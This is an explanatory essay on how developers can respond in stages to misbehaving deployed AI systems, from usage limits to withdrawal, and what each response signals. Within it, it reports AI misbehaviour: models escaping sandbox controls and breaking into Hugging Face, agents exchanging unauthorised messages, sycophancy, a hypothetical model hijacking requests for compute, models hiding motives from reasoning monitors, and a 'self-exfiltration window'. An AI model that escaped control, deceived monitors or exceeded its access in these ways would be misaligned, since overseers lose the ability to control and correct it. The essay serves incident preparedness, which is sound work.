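# Responding in stages to a misbehaving deployed AI system, and what the response signals

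## What a staged response is, and who reads it

A staged response to a misbehaving AI system begins with a partial measure, such as a limit on who may use a feature, and becomes stricter or looser as evidence comes in. The alternative is to end all access at once. The choice affects how much more harm the system does and how seriously outsiders believe the company takes the problem.

Both effects were visible in January 2026. For about a week, users of the social network X had been asking Grok, the built-in chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, to turn photographs of real women and children into sexualised images. On 9 January X limited the image tool to paying subscribers. According to *Lawmakers and victims criticize the choice to limit Grok’s AI image generation* (Nolan, 2026), the British government called the step "insulting" to victims. The prime minister's spokesperson added that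 the change proved X could move swiftly when it wanted to, The Independent reported.

That last remark is about the company's will, not about whether the limit worked. The limit had a large gap, because people who paid nothing could still make images through Grok's own app and website, according to Holyrood, a Scottish politics magazine. A developer deciding whether to act in stages, stop at once, or follow rules written beforehand therefore has to weigh both how the measure will affect the system's behaviour and what others will infer from it. These two considerations may favour different choices.

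Better testing before release would make this question arise less often but would not remove it. *Deployment Corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023), a plan for handling incidents with advanced AI models, gives several reasons. Tests cover only some of the uses people will find for a model, and some faults appear only when the model interacts with other software or faces determined attackers. A deceptive model might recognise a test and behave well until it is over. Models can also become more capable after release. In one of the paper's invented scenarios, a company raises its hourly limit on customer requests, and agent software that used to stall after a few minutes starts to work, including for people running a campaign to destabilise a small country.

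### Developers, operators and misbehaviour

A *developer* is the company that trains a model and controls access to it, as xAI does with Grok. An *operator* is a business or person that builds on a developer's model or runs it for others. For example, a bank is an operator if its customer-service assistant sends customers' questions to another company's model.

*Internal deployment* is the use of a model by the developer's own staff, before or without public release. *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025) cites Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 as models that staff appear to have used before the public could. Sources disagree on what the term covers. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) reserves it for systems available only inside the developing organisation. Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*,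 define it by the work the model does, such as AI research or generating training data, because a definition based on availability would miss models that do this work once customers can use them too.

Internal systems often run with fewer limits than public ones. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* notes that companies use "helpful-only" versions, which comply with any request. It also notes that an internal research system may be able to run code on company servers and change production systems, which an external chatbot cannot do. Serious misbehaviour can therefore happen without anyone outside the company seeing it or the response.

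*Misbehaviour* means that a system acts against its instructions, its authorised scope or its developer's stated rules. A coding agent misbehaves if its user asks it to repair one file and it deletes a database. *Misuse* is conduct by a person, as when a fraudster has a chatbot write scam letters and the chatbot works as designed. The glossary of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines "malfunction" as a failure to operate as intended and "misalignment" as a propensity to act in ways that conflict with human intentions. Either can cause misbehaviour. The term "misbehaviour" describes conduct without specifying its cause, which is useful on the first day of an incident, when the developer usually does not know it.

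Grok is a borderline case of a misbehaving system. Users asked for the images, so much of the episode was misuse. But Henry Ajder, a deepfakes expert, told Nolan that the paid limit brought no "meaningful limitations to the model itself", which places part of the fault in the system. The case is more useful as evidence of how people read a partial response than as an example of a model not following its instructions.

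### Hosted models and published weights

A developer can respond in stages only if it still controls the model. That depends on who holds the *weights*, the numbers learned in training that determine the model's output for a given input.

A hosted model's weights stay on servers that the developer controls, and the model runs there whether a user types into an app or sends requests from other software through an API (application programming interface). The developer can therefore intervene every time the model runs. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) lists what the developer can do: monitor use, limit its rate, detect anomalies, revoke access, update safeguards, investigate abuse and discontinue the model. Once somebody downloads the weights, the developer loses all these powers over that copy. Its new holder can retrain it, remove its safety mechanisms, connect it to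 tools and pass it on, all without the developer's knowledge.

*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) illustrates the difference with two OpenAI models. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a hosted model, and outside evaluators then found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI restored the previous version, a step known as a *rollback*. OpenAI also published the weights of gpt-oss-120b, which people were downloading more than three million times a month from the hosting site Hugging Face when the paper was written. If that model had shown the same fault, OpenAI could have published a corrected version, but it could not have made anyone switch to it.

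According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, sites such as Hugging Face and GitHub can remove a model after it is published, which makes it harder for casual users to get. Motivated users can still find a copy stored or posted elsewhere, and operators who have built the model into their products keep its flaws until they choose to update. For this reason, *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) emphasizes decisions made before publication, including *staged release*, in which a developer opens access gradually and watches what happens at each step. Staged release widens access to a model that has not yet caused trouble, whereas a staged response usually starts by narrowing access to one that has.

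Hosting a model gives its developer control only while the weights stay secret. Thieves could run a stolen model without the developer's restrictions, although the *International AI Safety Report 2026* reported no confirmed public case as of December 2025.

### Stages, suspension and withdrawal

In a *staged response*, a developer first restricts a misbehaving system in a limited way, then lifts or tightens the restriction depending on whether the problem persists. For example, a developer's coding agent starts to open files it has no permission to read, and on Monday the developer cuts the number of tasks it may run per hour. On Friday the developer checks the logs, then lifts the limit if the problem has gone or turns off file access altogether if it persists. O'Brien and colleagues call the individual measures "deployment corrections" and treat them as a toolbox from which a developer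 picks according to the type and severity of the risk.

A *suspension* temporarily ends all access to a model or feature. McCann (2026), in *Anthropic Restores Fable 5 and Mythos*, describes the suspension of two of Anthropic's Claude models, which went offline for every customer on 12 June 2026 and came back on 1 July. A *withdrawal* ends access permanently. O'Brien and colleagues recount that Microsoft withdrew its early chatbot Tay after 16 hours because of its toxic output, before other businesses had come to depend on it.

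A suspension and a withdrawal look the same to a user who finds the model gone. They differ in whether access will return and on what conditions, so if the developer doesn't make this clear, its operators won't know whether to wait or move elsewhere.

### Resolve and costly signals

*Resolve* is the willingness to accept losses in order to stop the misbehaviour. For example, a developer shows resolve by giving up a week of revenue from a popular agent to find out why it deletes files. Outsiders cannot observe resolve directly, and a developer with little of it still has good reason to claim a lot. *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, an international relations paper, explains that people cannot credibly reveal private information just by stating it when others know they have an incentive to bluff. The best-known solution is a *costly signal*, an act that shows resolve because it brings losses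 that someone without resolve would be unwilling to accept.

Suppose any developer gains 10 if observers believe it intends to repair the fault. A resolved developer, which does intend to, loses 6 by suspending the system for a week, since its engineers would have needed some of that downtime anyway. An unresolved developer loses 15. Only the resolved developer comes out ahead by suspending, so observers can infer resolve from the suspension. If the two would lose only 1 and 2 from a mild usage cap, both come out ahead by imposing it, and observers learn nothing. In general, an act tells the two apart when *c*<sub>r</sub> < *b* < *c*<sub>u</sub>, where *b* is the value of being believed and *c*<sub>r</sub> and *c*<sub>u</sub> are the losses to the resolved and the unresolved developer.

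This condition does not depend on how much of the system the developer turns off. Partly limiting its most profitable feature may be a stronger signal than fully suspending a product that hardly anyone uses.

Costs can also arise at different times. A policy brief from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, sorts costly signals in AI into four mechanisms. Sunk costs are incurred from the start, such as revenue lost during a suspension. A sender ties its hands by making a public commitment that would be costly to break, such as a promise to withdraw the model if the behaviour returns. Instalment costs come later and recur, as with continuing outside verification. Reducible costs come up front, but the sender can recover them over time, as it might with an investment in models that are easier to interpret.

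*Under-signalling* means responding in a way that makes observers underestimate the problem or the developer's will to fix it. A developer under-signals if it has fifty engineers working on a dangerous fault but announces only a "temporary adjustment to usage limits". Whether a response under-signals depends on facts that observers may not have. The paid limit under-signalled if xAI was determined to end the abuse of Grok, but if it was not, the British government may have read the signal correctly.

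### Senders and readers

The sender of a response is usually the developer, but it can be a government. The June suspension began with a US government directive that barred foreign nationals from Fable 5 and Mythos 5. In a statement quoted by Willison (2026), Anthropic wrote that the net effect was to force it to disable both models for all customers, and that the letter gave no specific details of the national security concern. Other readers could therefore see that the government was willing to act, but not what it had found. The immediate commercial cost fell on Anthropic and its customers. Such an order hurts the government only so far as it loses political support or reputation by issuing it.

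A response has at least five groups of readers. The closest is the developer's own staff, including safety teams, and its board members, who want to know whether management takes its own rules seriously. Charnock and colleagues list assurance to these insiders as one benefit of disclosing how a company uses and safeguards its internal models. An engineer who reports a fault and sees the company respond with only a usage cap may be less willing to report the next one.

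Operators worry about whether the service will be available tomorrow, and in what form. A shutdown can break their applications, and O'Brien and colleagues warn that in some industries it could lead to deaths. They want developers to notify customers, arrange fallbacks and state in contracts, before any incident, that restrictions are possible.

Rival developers first need to learn whether their own models share the fault. They then need to judge whether a competitor's restraint sets a standard to match or leaves a gap in the market to fill. Charnock and colleagues expect disclosure to have opposing effects. A company may copy visible good practice to look "best in class", but it may also speed up on learning that a competitor has moved more computing power to internal research. *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* (2023) treats the difficulty as a collective action problem,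 in which even well-meaning companies cannot adopt better practices alone.

Governments read a response to decide whether they can leave the matter to the developer. They often lack a standard of their own for deciding this. In *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025) found no clear thresholds for when an AI system's escape from human oversight should trigger an emergency response. Without such thresholds, governments judge the situation partly by the developer's conduct. With internal deployment, they may have little other evidence. California's SB 53 requires developers to submit quarterly summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, but according to *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, it provides no independent way to verify them.

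The public, including the people a system has harmed, wants to know whether the harm will stop and who will be held responsible. It generally has the least information, often only the announcement and its own experience of the product.

All these readers see the same measure, but they may interpret it differently. A quiet usage cap may reassure an operator that the service will continue but convince a regulator that the developer is stalling. The CSET brief warns that officials may misinterpret signals when they lack context, and that companies may count costs differently from governments.

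### Three positions

One position is that the developer should act in stages. The developer first sets a limit based on what it knows about the fault, keeps the rest of the service running, and tightens or relaxes the limit as evidence comes in.

A second position is that the developer should suspend all access as soon as it confirms serious misbehaviour, and restore access only after it has found the cause and shown that the repair works.

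The third view is that, before any incident, developers or governments should write down which conditions oblige the developer to take a given measure (the *triggers*) and what the developer must show before lifting a restriction (the *resumption standard*).

These positions can be combined. O'Brien and colleagues want developers to have a graduated set of measures and to establish triggers beforehand. A rule written in advance can require either a usage cap or a full stop.

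## The measures available, from usage limits to withdrawal

Developers choose from the same measures whether they act in stages, stop at once or follow rules written beforehand. O'Brien and colleagues sort these measures into five classes: limits on users, limits on frequency of use, limits on capabilities or features, limits on use cases, and shutdown. A developer can combine them, for example by giving outside auditors the full model while customers get a version that cannot act on its own in high-stakes work.

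Three more measures fit these classes only loosely. A developer can bring back an earlier version of the model, retrain the current one, or leave it running and watch it more closely.

### Limits on users and on frequency of use

A limit on users controls who can reach the model. A *blocklist* shuts out particular people or groups, and an *allowlist* shuts out everyone except those the developer has approved. Restricting Grok's image tool to paying users worked like an allowlist. An essay on incidents after release in Tech Policy Press (2024) listed blocking users among the fastest ways to manage an incident in progress. A block is equally simple to lift. Blocked users notice it immediately, though others may not.

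Blocking is harder when people reach the model through an operator's product, because the developer may see only the operator's account. O'Brien and colleagues note that to block one person, the developer may need operators to verify their customers' identities and share data about them.

User limits work best against misuse, because a model that is itself misbehaving will keep doing so for everyone who still has access. In one of the invented scenarios in *Deployment Corrections*, a model hijacks other customers' requests to gain computing power for its own task. An automatic limit cuts off all but a few essential customers, who still get unrelated answers to about 15% of their requests. The limit reduces the number of people exposed, and the remaining faulty answers help staff work out what is happening, but the hijacking stops only when they shut the model down.

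A frequency limit caps how much people can use the model in a given time. The developer can cap the number of prompts, calls the model makes to other software, end users, or applications that operators build on the model. On a service that already meters use, this can mean changing one setting, and the developer can later raise the cap gradually. The cap affects heavy users first and may never affect light users.

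Such a cap suits harms that grow with volume, such as mass phishing, and can give the developer time to investigate. It does little to stop an agent that can delete a database with one command. It also slows useful work unless the developer makes exceptions. In another of the paper's scenarios, the company that had raised its hourly request limit restores the old limit but exempts approved customers in emergency services and energy.

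### Limits on capabilities, features and uses

A capability limit removes or weakens something the model can do and leaves the rest available. The developer can shorten the context window, the amount of text the model can take into account at once, or restart each session after a set number of exchanges. The developer can also stop customers from fine-tuning the model (training it further for their own purposes), filter dangerous outputs, or prevent an agent from setting itself new sub-goals.

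Microsoft's *Incident response readiness for AI systems*, a guide for organisations that run AI, assigns content filters and blocks on known bad inputs to the first hour of a response. A filter catches only what it recognises and leaves the underlying model unchanged. Developers can usually reverse these limits easily, but the effect on operators may be severe. If the developer halves the context window, any application that sends prompts longer than the new limit will fail.

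In an early case from February 2023, Microsoft combined a capability limit with a frequency limit. It was testing a chatbot in its Bing search engine with a limited group of users, and in long conversations the chatbot sometimes went off topic or gave rude replies. Microsoft capped use at 5 turns per session and 50 turns a day, where a turn is one question and one reply. After five turns the user had to start a new topic, which cleared the model's context. According to Microsoft's post announcing the cap, *The new Bing & Edge*, very long sessions could confuse the underlying model.

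The daily cap only reduced use. The session cap addressed the fault more directly by preventing the long conversations in which it appeared, while still letting people search and hold short chats. Microsoft added that only about 1% of conversations had 50 or more messages, but that figure is a poor guide to how many people the cap affected, because the cap ended conversations after five turns, or ten messages. Windows Central's *Microsoft raises chat limits on Bing, plans to increase cap even further* describes a backlash on social media.

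Microsoft began relaxing the cap the following week, raising it to 6 turns per session and 60 a day. The company explained in *The new Bing and Edge increasing limits on chat sessions* that internal testing would not typically have uncovered such long sessions, and that many users wanted them back. The daily limit rose to 100 on 24 February, and on 8 March the limits became 10 per session and 120 a day, according to Digital Trends' *Microsoft tests the daily turn limit of Bing Chat once again* (2023). Pureinfotech's *Microsoft ups Bing AI chats per session and day limits* (2023) records increases to 15 and 150, then to 20 and 200 by 25 March. Windows Central's *Bing Chat increases turn limit to 30* (2023) reported that a Microsoft executive announced limits of 30 and 300 on 1 June.

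Both limits ended up at six times their original level after more than three months. When Yusuf Mehdi, another Microsoft executive, announced the increase of 8 March, he credited steady engineering progress on quality. He did not name a test that the chatbot had passed, so outsiders could see each increase but not what had justified it. Microsoft also added a turn counter beneath every reply, so even people who never reached the cap could see it.

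A developer can limit a model's use cases by banning high-stakes applications, offering narrower versions trained for particular jobs, or cutting the model off from tools such as web browsing. If the developer controls the connection to a tool, it can withdraw the tool immediately, as OpenAI did in July 2026 when it paused research runs that could execute code or reach the internet. It can ban a type of application just as quickly, but to enforce the ban it has to know what operators are building. The affected operators notice and may have to redesign their products. A model that loses its tools can still give bad advice, though it can no longer act on that advice directly.

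### Shutdown

O'Brien and colleagues list four measures under shutdown. The developer can remove the model from the market, cut power to the machines that host it, destroy the model and its associated data, or bar its return until independent reviewers approve it. Removing the model from the market and barring its return until approval can both be part of a suspension, since the developer may later restore access. Destroying the model makes a withdrawal irreversible.

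Removal stops more harm than any narrower limit, and every customer notices it. It may not stop all use, because staff may continue to run a model that customers can no longer reach. A developer that wants to end internal deployment has to do so separately. Removing only the latest version may not be enough if earlier versions share the fault, so the paper's category of market removal also covers previous versions.

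A developer can remove a model quickly if few people depend on it. Meta withdrew Galactica, a model for scientific text, after three days in 2022 because it made things up. O'Brien and colleagues worry that companies will become less willing to withdraw a model once many operators have built on it. Restoring access after a suspension may be technically easy, but customers who have moved to a competitor may not return.

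### Rollback, retraining and closer monitoring

A rollback can remove a fault while keeping the service open, if the fault is new. OpenAI's rollback of GPT-4o in April 2025, the flattery case mentioned earlier, shows how long this can take. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company began releasing the update to ChatGPT users on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. It watched early use over the next two days and concluded by Sunday that the model was behaving badly. Besides flattering people, the model was validating their doubts, fuelling anger and urging impulsive actions.

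Late on Sunday OpenAI changed the *system prompt*, the standing instructions that a model receives before a conversation. OpenAI says this quickly reduced much of the harm. The full rollback began on Monday 28 April and took about 24 hours, because engineers wanted to keep the service stable and avoid introducing new problems. Free users got the old version back first. The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025) reports that chief executive Sam Altman said on 29 April that paying users would follow later that day. The fault lasted about five days from the start of the release, and OpenAI took more than half of that time to notice it and decide what to do.

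The rollback also removed any benefits of the update, which OpenAI had intended to improve the use of memory and recent data. Regular users are likely to notice a rollback, and operators may find that prompts written for the newer version no longer work well. Releasing the newer version again makes sense only after it has been repaired.

*Retraining* changes the model itself. The developer trains it on examples of the right conduct, or rewards that conduct during reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model learns by trial and error. In July 2026, for example, OpenAI reported that its models had become worse at remembering instructions during long tasks. It trained that ability, and the resulting model stayed within its instructions for longer.

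In Microsoft's guide, this kind of repair comes days or weeks into a response. Checking the result is also slow, because a model can answer the same input differently each time, so one good test run proves little. O'Brien and colleagues add that a repair can introduce new faults, and that training a model on human feedback steers it away from dangerous outputs without removing the underlying capability. Users may see no interruption during the work, but the repair doesn't protect them until the new version arrives, so a developer will often need a temporary limit.

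*Closer monitoring* keeps the model available and makes it more likely that somebody catches the next failure. It protects people only if detecting a failure leads to a response. OpenAI's July post describes a monitor that reviews an agent's whole sequence of actions, pauses the session when something looks wrong and alerts the user. The user can let the work continue if the alarm was false. Other users' sessions continue. If alerts go only to staff, outsiders may not know that the developer has responded.

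Monitors also miss things. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* describes a test in which Anthropic ran 40 simulated attacks against its monitoring. The monitoring missed the same 20 attacks in all ten trials and caught only eight in all ten. The attacks were deliberately hard to catch, so the results do not give a failure rate for ordinary use, but they do make monitoring alone a weak safeguard against a model that may be hiding what it does.

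### What must exist before an incident

O'Brien and colleagues place the measures within a process of four phases, which they adapted from cybersecurity.

In the first phase, *preparation*, the developer works out what could go wrong, sets thresholds for acting and writes a plan that gives each person a role. In one of the paper's examples, evidence that someone has used a model to design a dangerous new pathogen triggers an emergency meeting. After the meeting, only safety-critical customers keep the current model, and everyone else gets the previous generation until the developer has fixed the problem.

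This example depends on a *fallback*, something customers can use while the main model is unavailable or restricted. It can be an older model, ordinary software or a person. The developer and its operators need to build and test the fallback in advance, since a hospital cannot hire night staff in the minutes after its AI service fails. A fallback model also has to be free of the main model's fault. In the hijacked-requests scenario, the company refuses to bring back any earlier model until it has checked whether that model could do the same thing.

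Someone must also have the authority to act. In the same scenario, the trouble starts at one in the morning, and by five the security team has traced it to a hack. The chief executive and the head of security are asleep, so the team leader consults the written plan and shuts the model down without further approval. O'Brien and colleagues leave open who should hold this power, but they point to Toyota's "Andon cord", which lets any worker on a production line stop it. Giving more people this authority makes it less likely that one manager's absence will delay a necessary shutdown, but it also creates more chances for a mistaken one.

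The paper recommends that contracts warn operators of possible restrictions, protect the developer when it restricts a model, and allow exceptions to any guaranteed minimum uptime, so that the developer is not under contractual pressure to restore a dangerous model early. The developer should also keep a list of safety-critical customers so that it can contact them first during an incident.

In the second phase, *monitoring and analysis*, the developer gathers information from its own tests and logs, outside researchers, users and the news. Staff sort each alert into a real incident, an approved activity such as a security exercise, or a false alarm, and pass serious cases to someone who can act. This last step can fail even when detection works. OpenAI admits in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that one of its teams saw agents exchanging unauthorised messages in late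 May 2026. The leaders who handled a related security incident on 5 July did not know how significant those messages were.

In the third phase, *execution*, the developer judges how severe the incident is, alerts the authorities and other companies where necessary, and applies the measures. It first contains the harm, perhaps by blocking an account, and then repairs the cause. Microsoft's guide schedules containment for the first hour, broader measures against related failures within 24 hours, and the lasting repair over days or weeks, with a period of observation after each stage. Microsoft also wants organisations to have at least one containment measure they can carry out within 60 minutes of declaring an incident, before anyone knows the cause.

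The fourth phase is *recovery and follow-up*. The developer tests the repair, ideally with outsiders, decides whether to restore the service, informs customers and may compensate them. It also investigates why its earlier checks missed the fault. After the GPT-4o rollback, OpenAI found that it had not tested specifically for flattery before release. Some expert testers had felt the model was slightly off, but the company had relied on favourable results from automated tests and a small trial with users. It then began adding tests for flattery to its release process.

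In December 2024, Tech Policy Press found that the published safety policies of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI lacked detailed plans for incidents after release. OpenAI has since published more specific procedures in response to a failure in its own research systems.

### Automatic stopping in 2026

Some failures develop too fast for people to meet and decide on a response. O'Brien and colleagues cite Knight Capital, a trading firm that lost $440 million in under an hour in 2012 because of a software fault. They suggest automatic measures where people would be too slow and manual ones where the situation needs judgement or the automatic system has missed something. If an automatic system reacts too readily, it interrupts useful work and staff learn to ignore its alerts. O'Brien and colleagues therefore propose a low threshold for mild measures such as filtering and a high one for shutdown.

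OpenAI's rule of August 2026 falls between manual and automatic stopping. In July, during internal cybersecurity tests, its models had escaped the controls meant to isolate them and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, the model-hosting site. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, describes automated monitors that look for signs of unauthorised access, data theft, destructive behaviour or attempts to defeat safeguards. The company aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of the monitors detecting concerning activity. The most serious alerts, such as a likely breach of a critical security boundary, page the safety, security and research teams. If those teams cannot establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

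The rule makes stopping the default when in doubt. A team that is still arguing after half an hour has to pause the run, whereas under a rule that required proof of danger it could let the run continue. The two intervals can still add up to an hour, about as long as Knight Capital's loss took, and the delay is longer if the monitors are slow to detect the behaviour. Staff can act sooner if they recognise the danger.

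People also still have to carry out the pause. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reports that a run stops if staff cannot clear the alert in time, but OpenAI itself says it expects the teams to pause the run. As of August, OpenAI was still working on a system to end evaluations if the people it pages do not respond within a short time, according to its technical report on the incident.

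The monitoring requirement covers RL runs and evaluations in which models use tools, for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. For Astra, a more capable model that OpenAI had not yet released, it covers all use with tools. The requirement therefore mainly governs work inside the company, so customers may not notice a pause. OpenAI says monitoring adds roughly 20% to the inference compute of the monitored work, meaning the computing used to run models rather than train them. The company has not disclosed what share of its total computing it monitors, according to The Next Web, so outsiders cannot work out how much compute monitoring uses overall.

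Part of the monitoring relies on the reasoning a model writes before it acts. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) points to research, some of it by Anthropic scientists, showing that this text does not always reflect a model's real motives. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said the company knew of the risk and had designed its training to make models less likely to conceal their motives. OpenAI also claims that its current system would have paged the security team more than a day before the models breached Hugging Face. This is encouraging, but the company made that assessment after studying the incident in detail, and the system may not do as well on a different kind of failure.

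OpenAI plans to automate more of its response to misbehaviour. In a post of 26 August, it describes monitoring with tiered responses and an end goal of "fully autonomous shutdown procedures for severe issues". It gives no date. Meanwhile, it is developing tools that would let staff halt evaluations across the company by type of work, agent or task. It has also promised clearer rules on who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it.

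Operators can buy a version of this control called "Agent Kill Switch", from Salesforce's MuleSoft. Axios reports that it lets an operator halt a single request, a session, an agent or a whole company account, and blocks the credentials the agent needs to continue. The company claims that the order holds even if the agent tries to evade it. Axios also notes that advanced AI systems run across many computers, so they cannot be shut off at a single point. An automatic shutdown has to reach every machine and every credential the system is using.

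### The measures compared

The times below run from the decision to act, for a developer that hosts the model and has prepared the measure in advance. The rollback time comes from the GPT-4o case, the retraining time comes from Microsoft's guide, and the others are estimates.

| Measure | Speed | Coverage | Reversibility | Visibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limits on users | Minutes to hours | Stops the people shut out; the model behaves the same for everyone else | Easy | Blocked users, and operators whose customers lose access |
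| Limits on frequency | Minutes to hours | Reduces the volume of all use; a single harmful act can still happen | Easy, and possible in small steps | Mainly heavy users, unless the product displays the limit |
| Limits on capabilities or features | About an hour for a filter; longer for changes to the model | Stops the chosen function or the outputs a filter recognises | Usually easy | People and applications that rely on the function |
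| Limits on use cases | Minutes to hours for a tool; slower to enforce for a type of application | Stops the chosen tools or applications | Easy for the developer, harder for operators who have redesigned products | Affected operators and their customers |
| Closer monitoring | Hours to extend an existing system; weeks or more to build one | Stops nothing unless a response follows; misses what it does not recognise | Easy | Mainly staff, unless it interrupts a user's session |
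| Rollback | About a day | Removes faults that the earlier version lacks | Possible, but sensible only after a repair | Regular users and operators |
| Retraining | Days or weeks | Reduces the behaviour it targets; may leave related faults or add new ones | Possible if the developer has kept the old version | Few people, unless the developer announces it |
| Suspension | Minutes to hours | Stops all access to the model or feature, though internal use may need a separate order | Technically easy; lost customers may not return | All users and operators |
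| Withdrawal | Minutes to hours, or longer with notice to operators | Same as suspension, but permanent | None intended; impossible if the developer destroys every copy | All users and operators |

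## The case for responding in stages

Supporters of a staged response want the first measure to be the mildest one likely to contain the harm, which may still be severe. In a hypothetical scenario from O'Brien and colleagues, attackers use a leaked rival model to break through a company's safety filters, and the company's own model starts giving out dangerous biological information. The company considers keeping access open for approved customers, but immediately removes the model for everyone because the attackers could hack those customers' accounts. The case for staging therefore applies where a partial measure has a realistic chance of working.

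### Uncertain evidence and early action

Early reports of misbehaviour are often wrong. Suppose an agent misbehaves in one session out of every 1,000, and a monitor catches 90% of those sessions but also flags 1% of the harmless ones. In 10,000 sessions, the monitor correctly flags 9 and wrongly flags about 100, so only about 8% of its alerts are real. A developer that suspended the agent at every alert would usually be responding to a false one. A mild limit causes much less disruption when the alert is false, and it gives staff time to check whether the alert is real.

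Even when an alert is genuine, operators may not know how serious the fault is. A log can show that an agent opened a forbidden file, but not whether it misread an instruction or was looking for a way around its restrictions. Somani and colleagues found no consensus on which capabilities could lead to a loss of control or which signs best warn of one.

Developers are also likely to act sooner if the measure would do less damage to their business. Restricting a model can reduce a company's revenue, harm its reputation and expose it to legal claims, and O'Brien and colleagues worry that these risks will lead companies to set too high a threshold for acting. They propose a range of partial measures partly to lower that threshold.

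Suppose a suspected fault would do 100 units of harm if it were real. Suspension would prevent all of that harm but cause a loss of 30 units, and a usage cap would prevent 60 units of harm but cause a loss of 1. A measure is worth taking when *p* > *L*/*H*, where *p* is the probability that the fault is real, *L* is the loss the measure causes and *H* is the harm it would prevent. If suspension is the only option, the developer should wait until *p* passes 30%. A usage cap is worth imposing once *p* passes about 1.7%, so a developer with that option can start protecting people while the evidence is still weak.

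### Watched use and dependence

Keeping a restricted model in use can reveal faults that tests miss, as long conversations with Microsoft's Bing chatbot did. OpenAI's monitor for agents is also based on the idea that use can reveal such faults.

The hijacked-requests scenario from O'Brien and colleagues shows how a staged response could help an investigation. With only essential customers still connected, the security team notices that the strange requests all concern biological data. Some of these customers confirm that they didn't send the requests, and the team concludes that somebody has hacked the service. Later tests show that the model itself did the hacking, after a user asked one copy to develop a universal antiviral.

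The team might have learned the same thing from saved logs after a full shutdown. The essential customers also received hours of wrong answers while the team gathered the extra evidence, and they were presumably the people least able to tolerate errors.

The last argument for staging is that people depend on the system. A clinic whose scheduling assistant slows down under a usage cap is better off than one that loses the assistant overnight. O'Brien and colleagues expect this dependence to grow as more people adopt AI models and use them for more sensitive work. Pressure from customers and shareholders not to restrict a model would grow too. Operators could reduce the harm from a restriction by preparing fallbacks, but O'Brien and colleagues concede that some will prepare inadequate ones even when their contracts require them. Dependence can also count against staging, because an assistant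 that gives patients the wrong doses is hurting the people who rely on it most.

### Accidental and adversarial loss of control

Whether to respond gradually may depend on the kind of failure. Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, applies this idea to catastrophes in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control. If regaining control is impossible, no response plan will help, and he recommends preventing such cases, for example by building robots that stop working unless people regularly reauthorise them. If regaining control is possible but extremely costly, he distinguishes two kinds of incident.

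*Accidental* loss of control results from how systems interact or how people rely on them. For instance, many AI agents competing for electricity might exhaust the supply before anyone can intervene. Gruetzemacher recommends circuit breakers for these incidents, meaning automatic cut-offs that engineers install beforehand and can reset quickly. Stock exchanges already halt trading when prices fall too fast, and nuclear reactors shut down when readings leave the safe range. A cut-off works here because disconnecting the systems from each other ends the harmful process. If the cut-off fails, the systems should disconnect by default.

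*Adversarial* loss of control means that an AI system deliberately undermines human control and adapts to what people do about it. He recommends graduated escalation in response. People authorise each step, and more severe steps need more senior approval. Each step stays in place until someone has verified that the threat is gone, because lifting it sooner would recreate the original situation.

He then sorts responses to both kinds of incident into three classes of severity.

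| Class | Scale of response | Accidental: automatic cut-offs | Adversarial: graduated escalation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | At most about one data centre | Kill switches, isolated environments, points where a person must approve an action | Closer monitoring, isolation of particular systems, AI tools that counter the rogue system |
| 1 | Significant restrictions on infrastructure | Emergency shutdowns by regulators, division of national networks, emergency controls on computing power | Network shutdowns, denial of computing power, a coordinated international response |
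| 2 | Widespread emergency shutdown of infrastructure | Simultaneous shutdowns in several countries, disconnection across borders | Shutdown of power and production, despite catastrophic side effects |

Gruetzemacher doubts that automatic cut-offs generally suit Class 2, because a false alarm would be disastrous. He makes an exception when people may have lost the ability to respond at all, but even then he wants extreme thresholds. He suggests that authorities should use a class of measures only when the incident does roughly as much damage as the measures would. This applies the argument from dependence to a whole society.

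A developer restricting its own product will almost always be working in Class 0, where the framework only partly supports responding in stages. It favours an immediate automatic cut-off for accidents and gradual escalation against an adversary. This seems backwards, because a hostile system gains the most from delay. Gruetzemacher himself describes a short "self-exfiltration window", in which a capable system has become independent but has not yet spread copies of itself, and gradual escalation could use up that time.

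The best reason to escalate slowly is that the highest steps, such as cutting off a country's electricity, can do enormous harm. This reason is much weaker if the highest step is switching off one commercial model. The developer would also need to know which kind of failure it faced. Gruetzemacher leaves detection outside the framework and lists the problem of telling the two kinds of failure apart as a limitation.

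### The enforcement pyramid

An older argument for escalation comes from research on how governments regulate business. Ayres and Braithwaite (1992), in *Responsive Regulation*, recommend that regulators use an *enforcement pyramid*. In their example, a regulator first tries to persuade a firm to obey the law. If the firm still doesn't comply, the regulator escalates through a warning letter, a civil fine, prosecution, suspension of the firm's licence, and finally revocation. It is a pyramid because most cases end near the bottom. A firm that starts to cooperate receives milder treatment again.

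The alternative is a regulator whose only power is drastic, such as taking a television station off the air. The regulator hardly ever uses this power, because politicians and the public would find it excessive for most offences. The stations know this, so they have little to fear. Ayres and Braithwaite point to the same pattern in criminal justice, where many police officers decline to arrest drunk drivers if the law makes prison mandatory.

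Suppose closure would cost a station 100, but the station puts the chance of closure at 1%, so its expected loss is 1. A fine of 10 with a 50% chance of being imposed has an expected loss of 5, which makes the smaller penalty the stronger threat. A range of sanctions also discourages stalling, because the penalty can rise with each delay. Otherwise, a firm can save money by negotiating for months before it complies.

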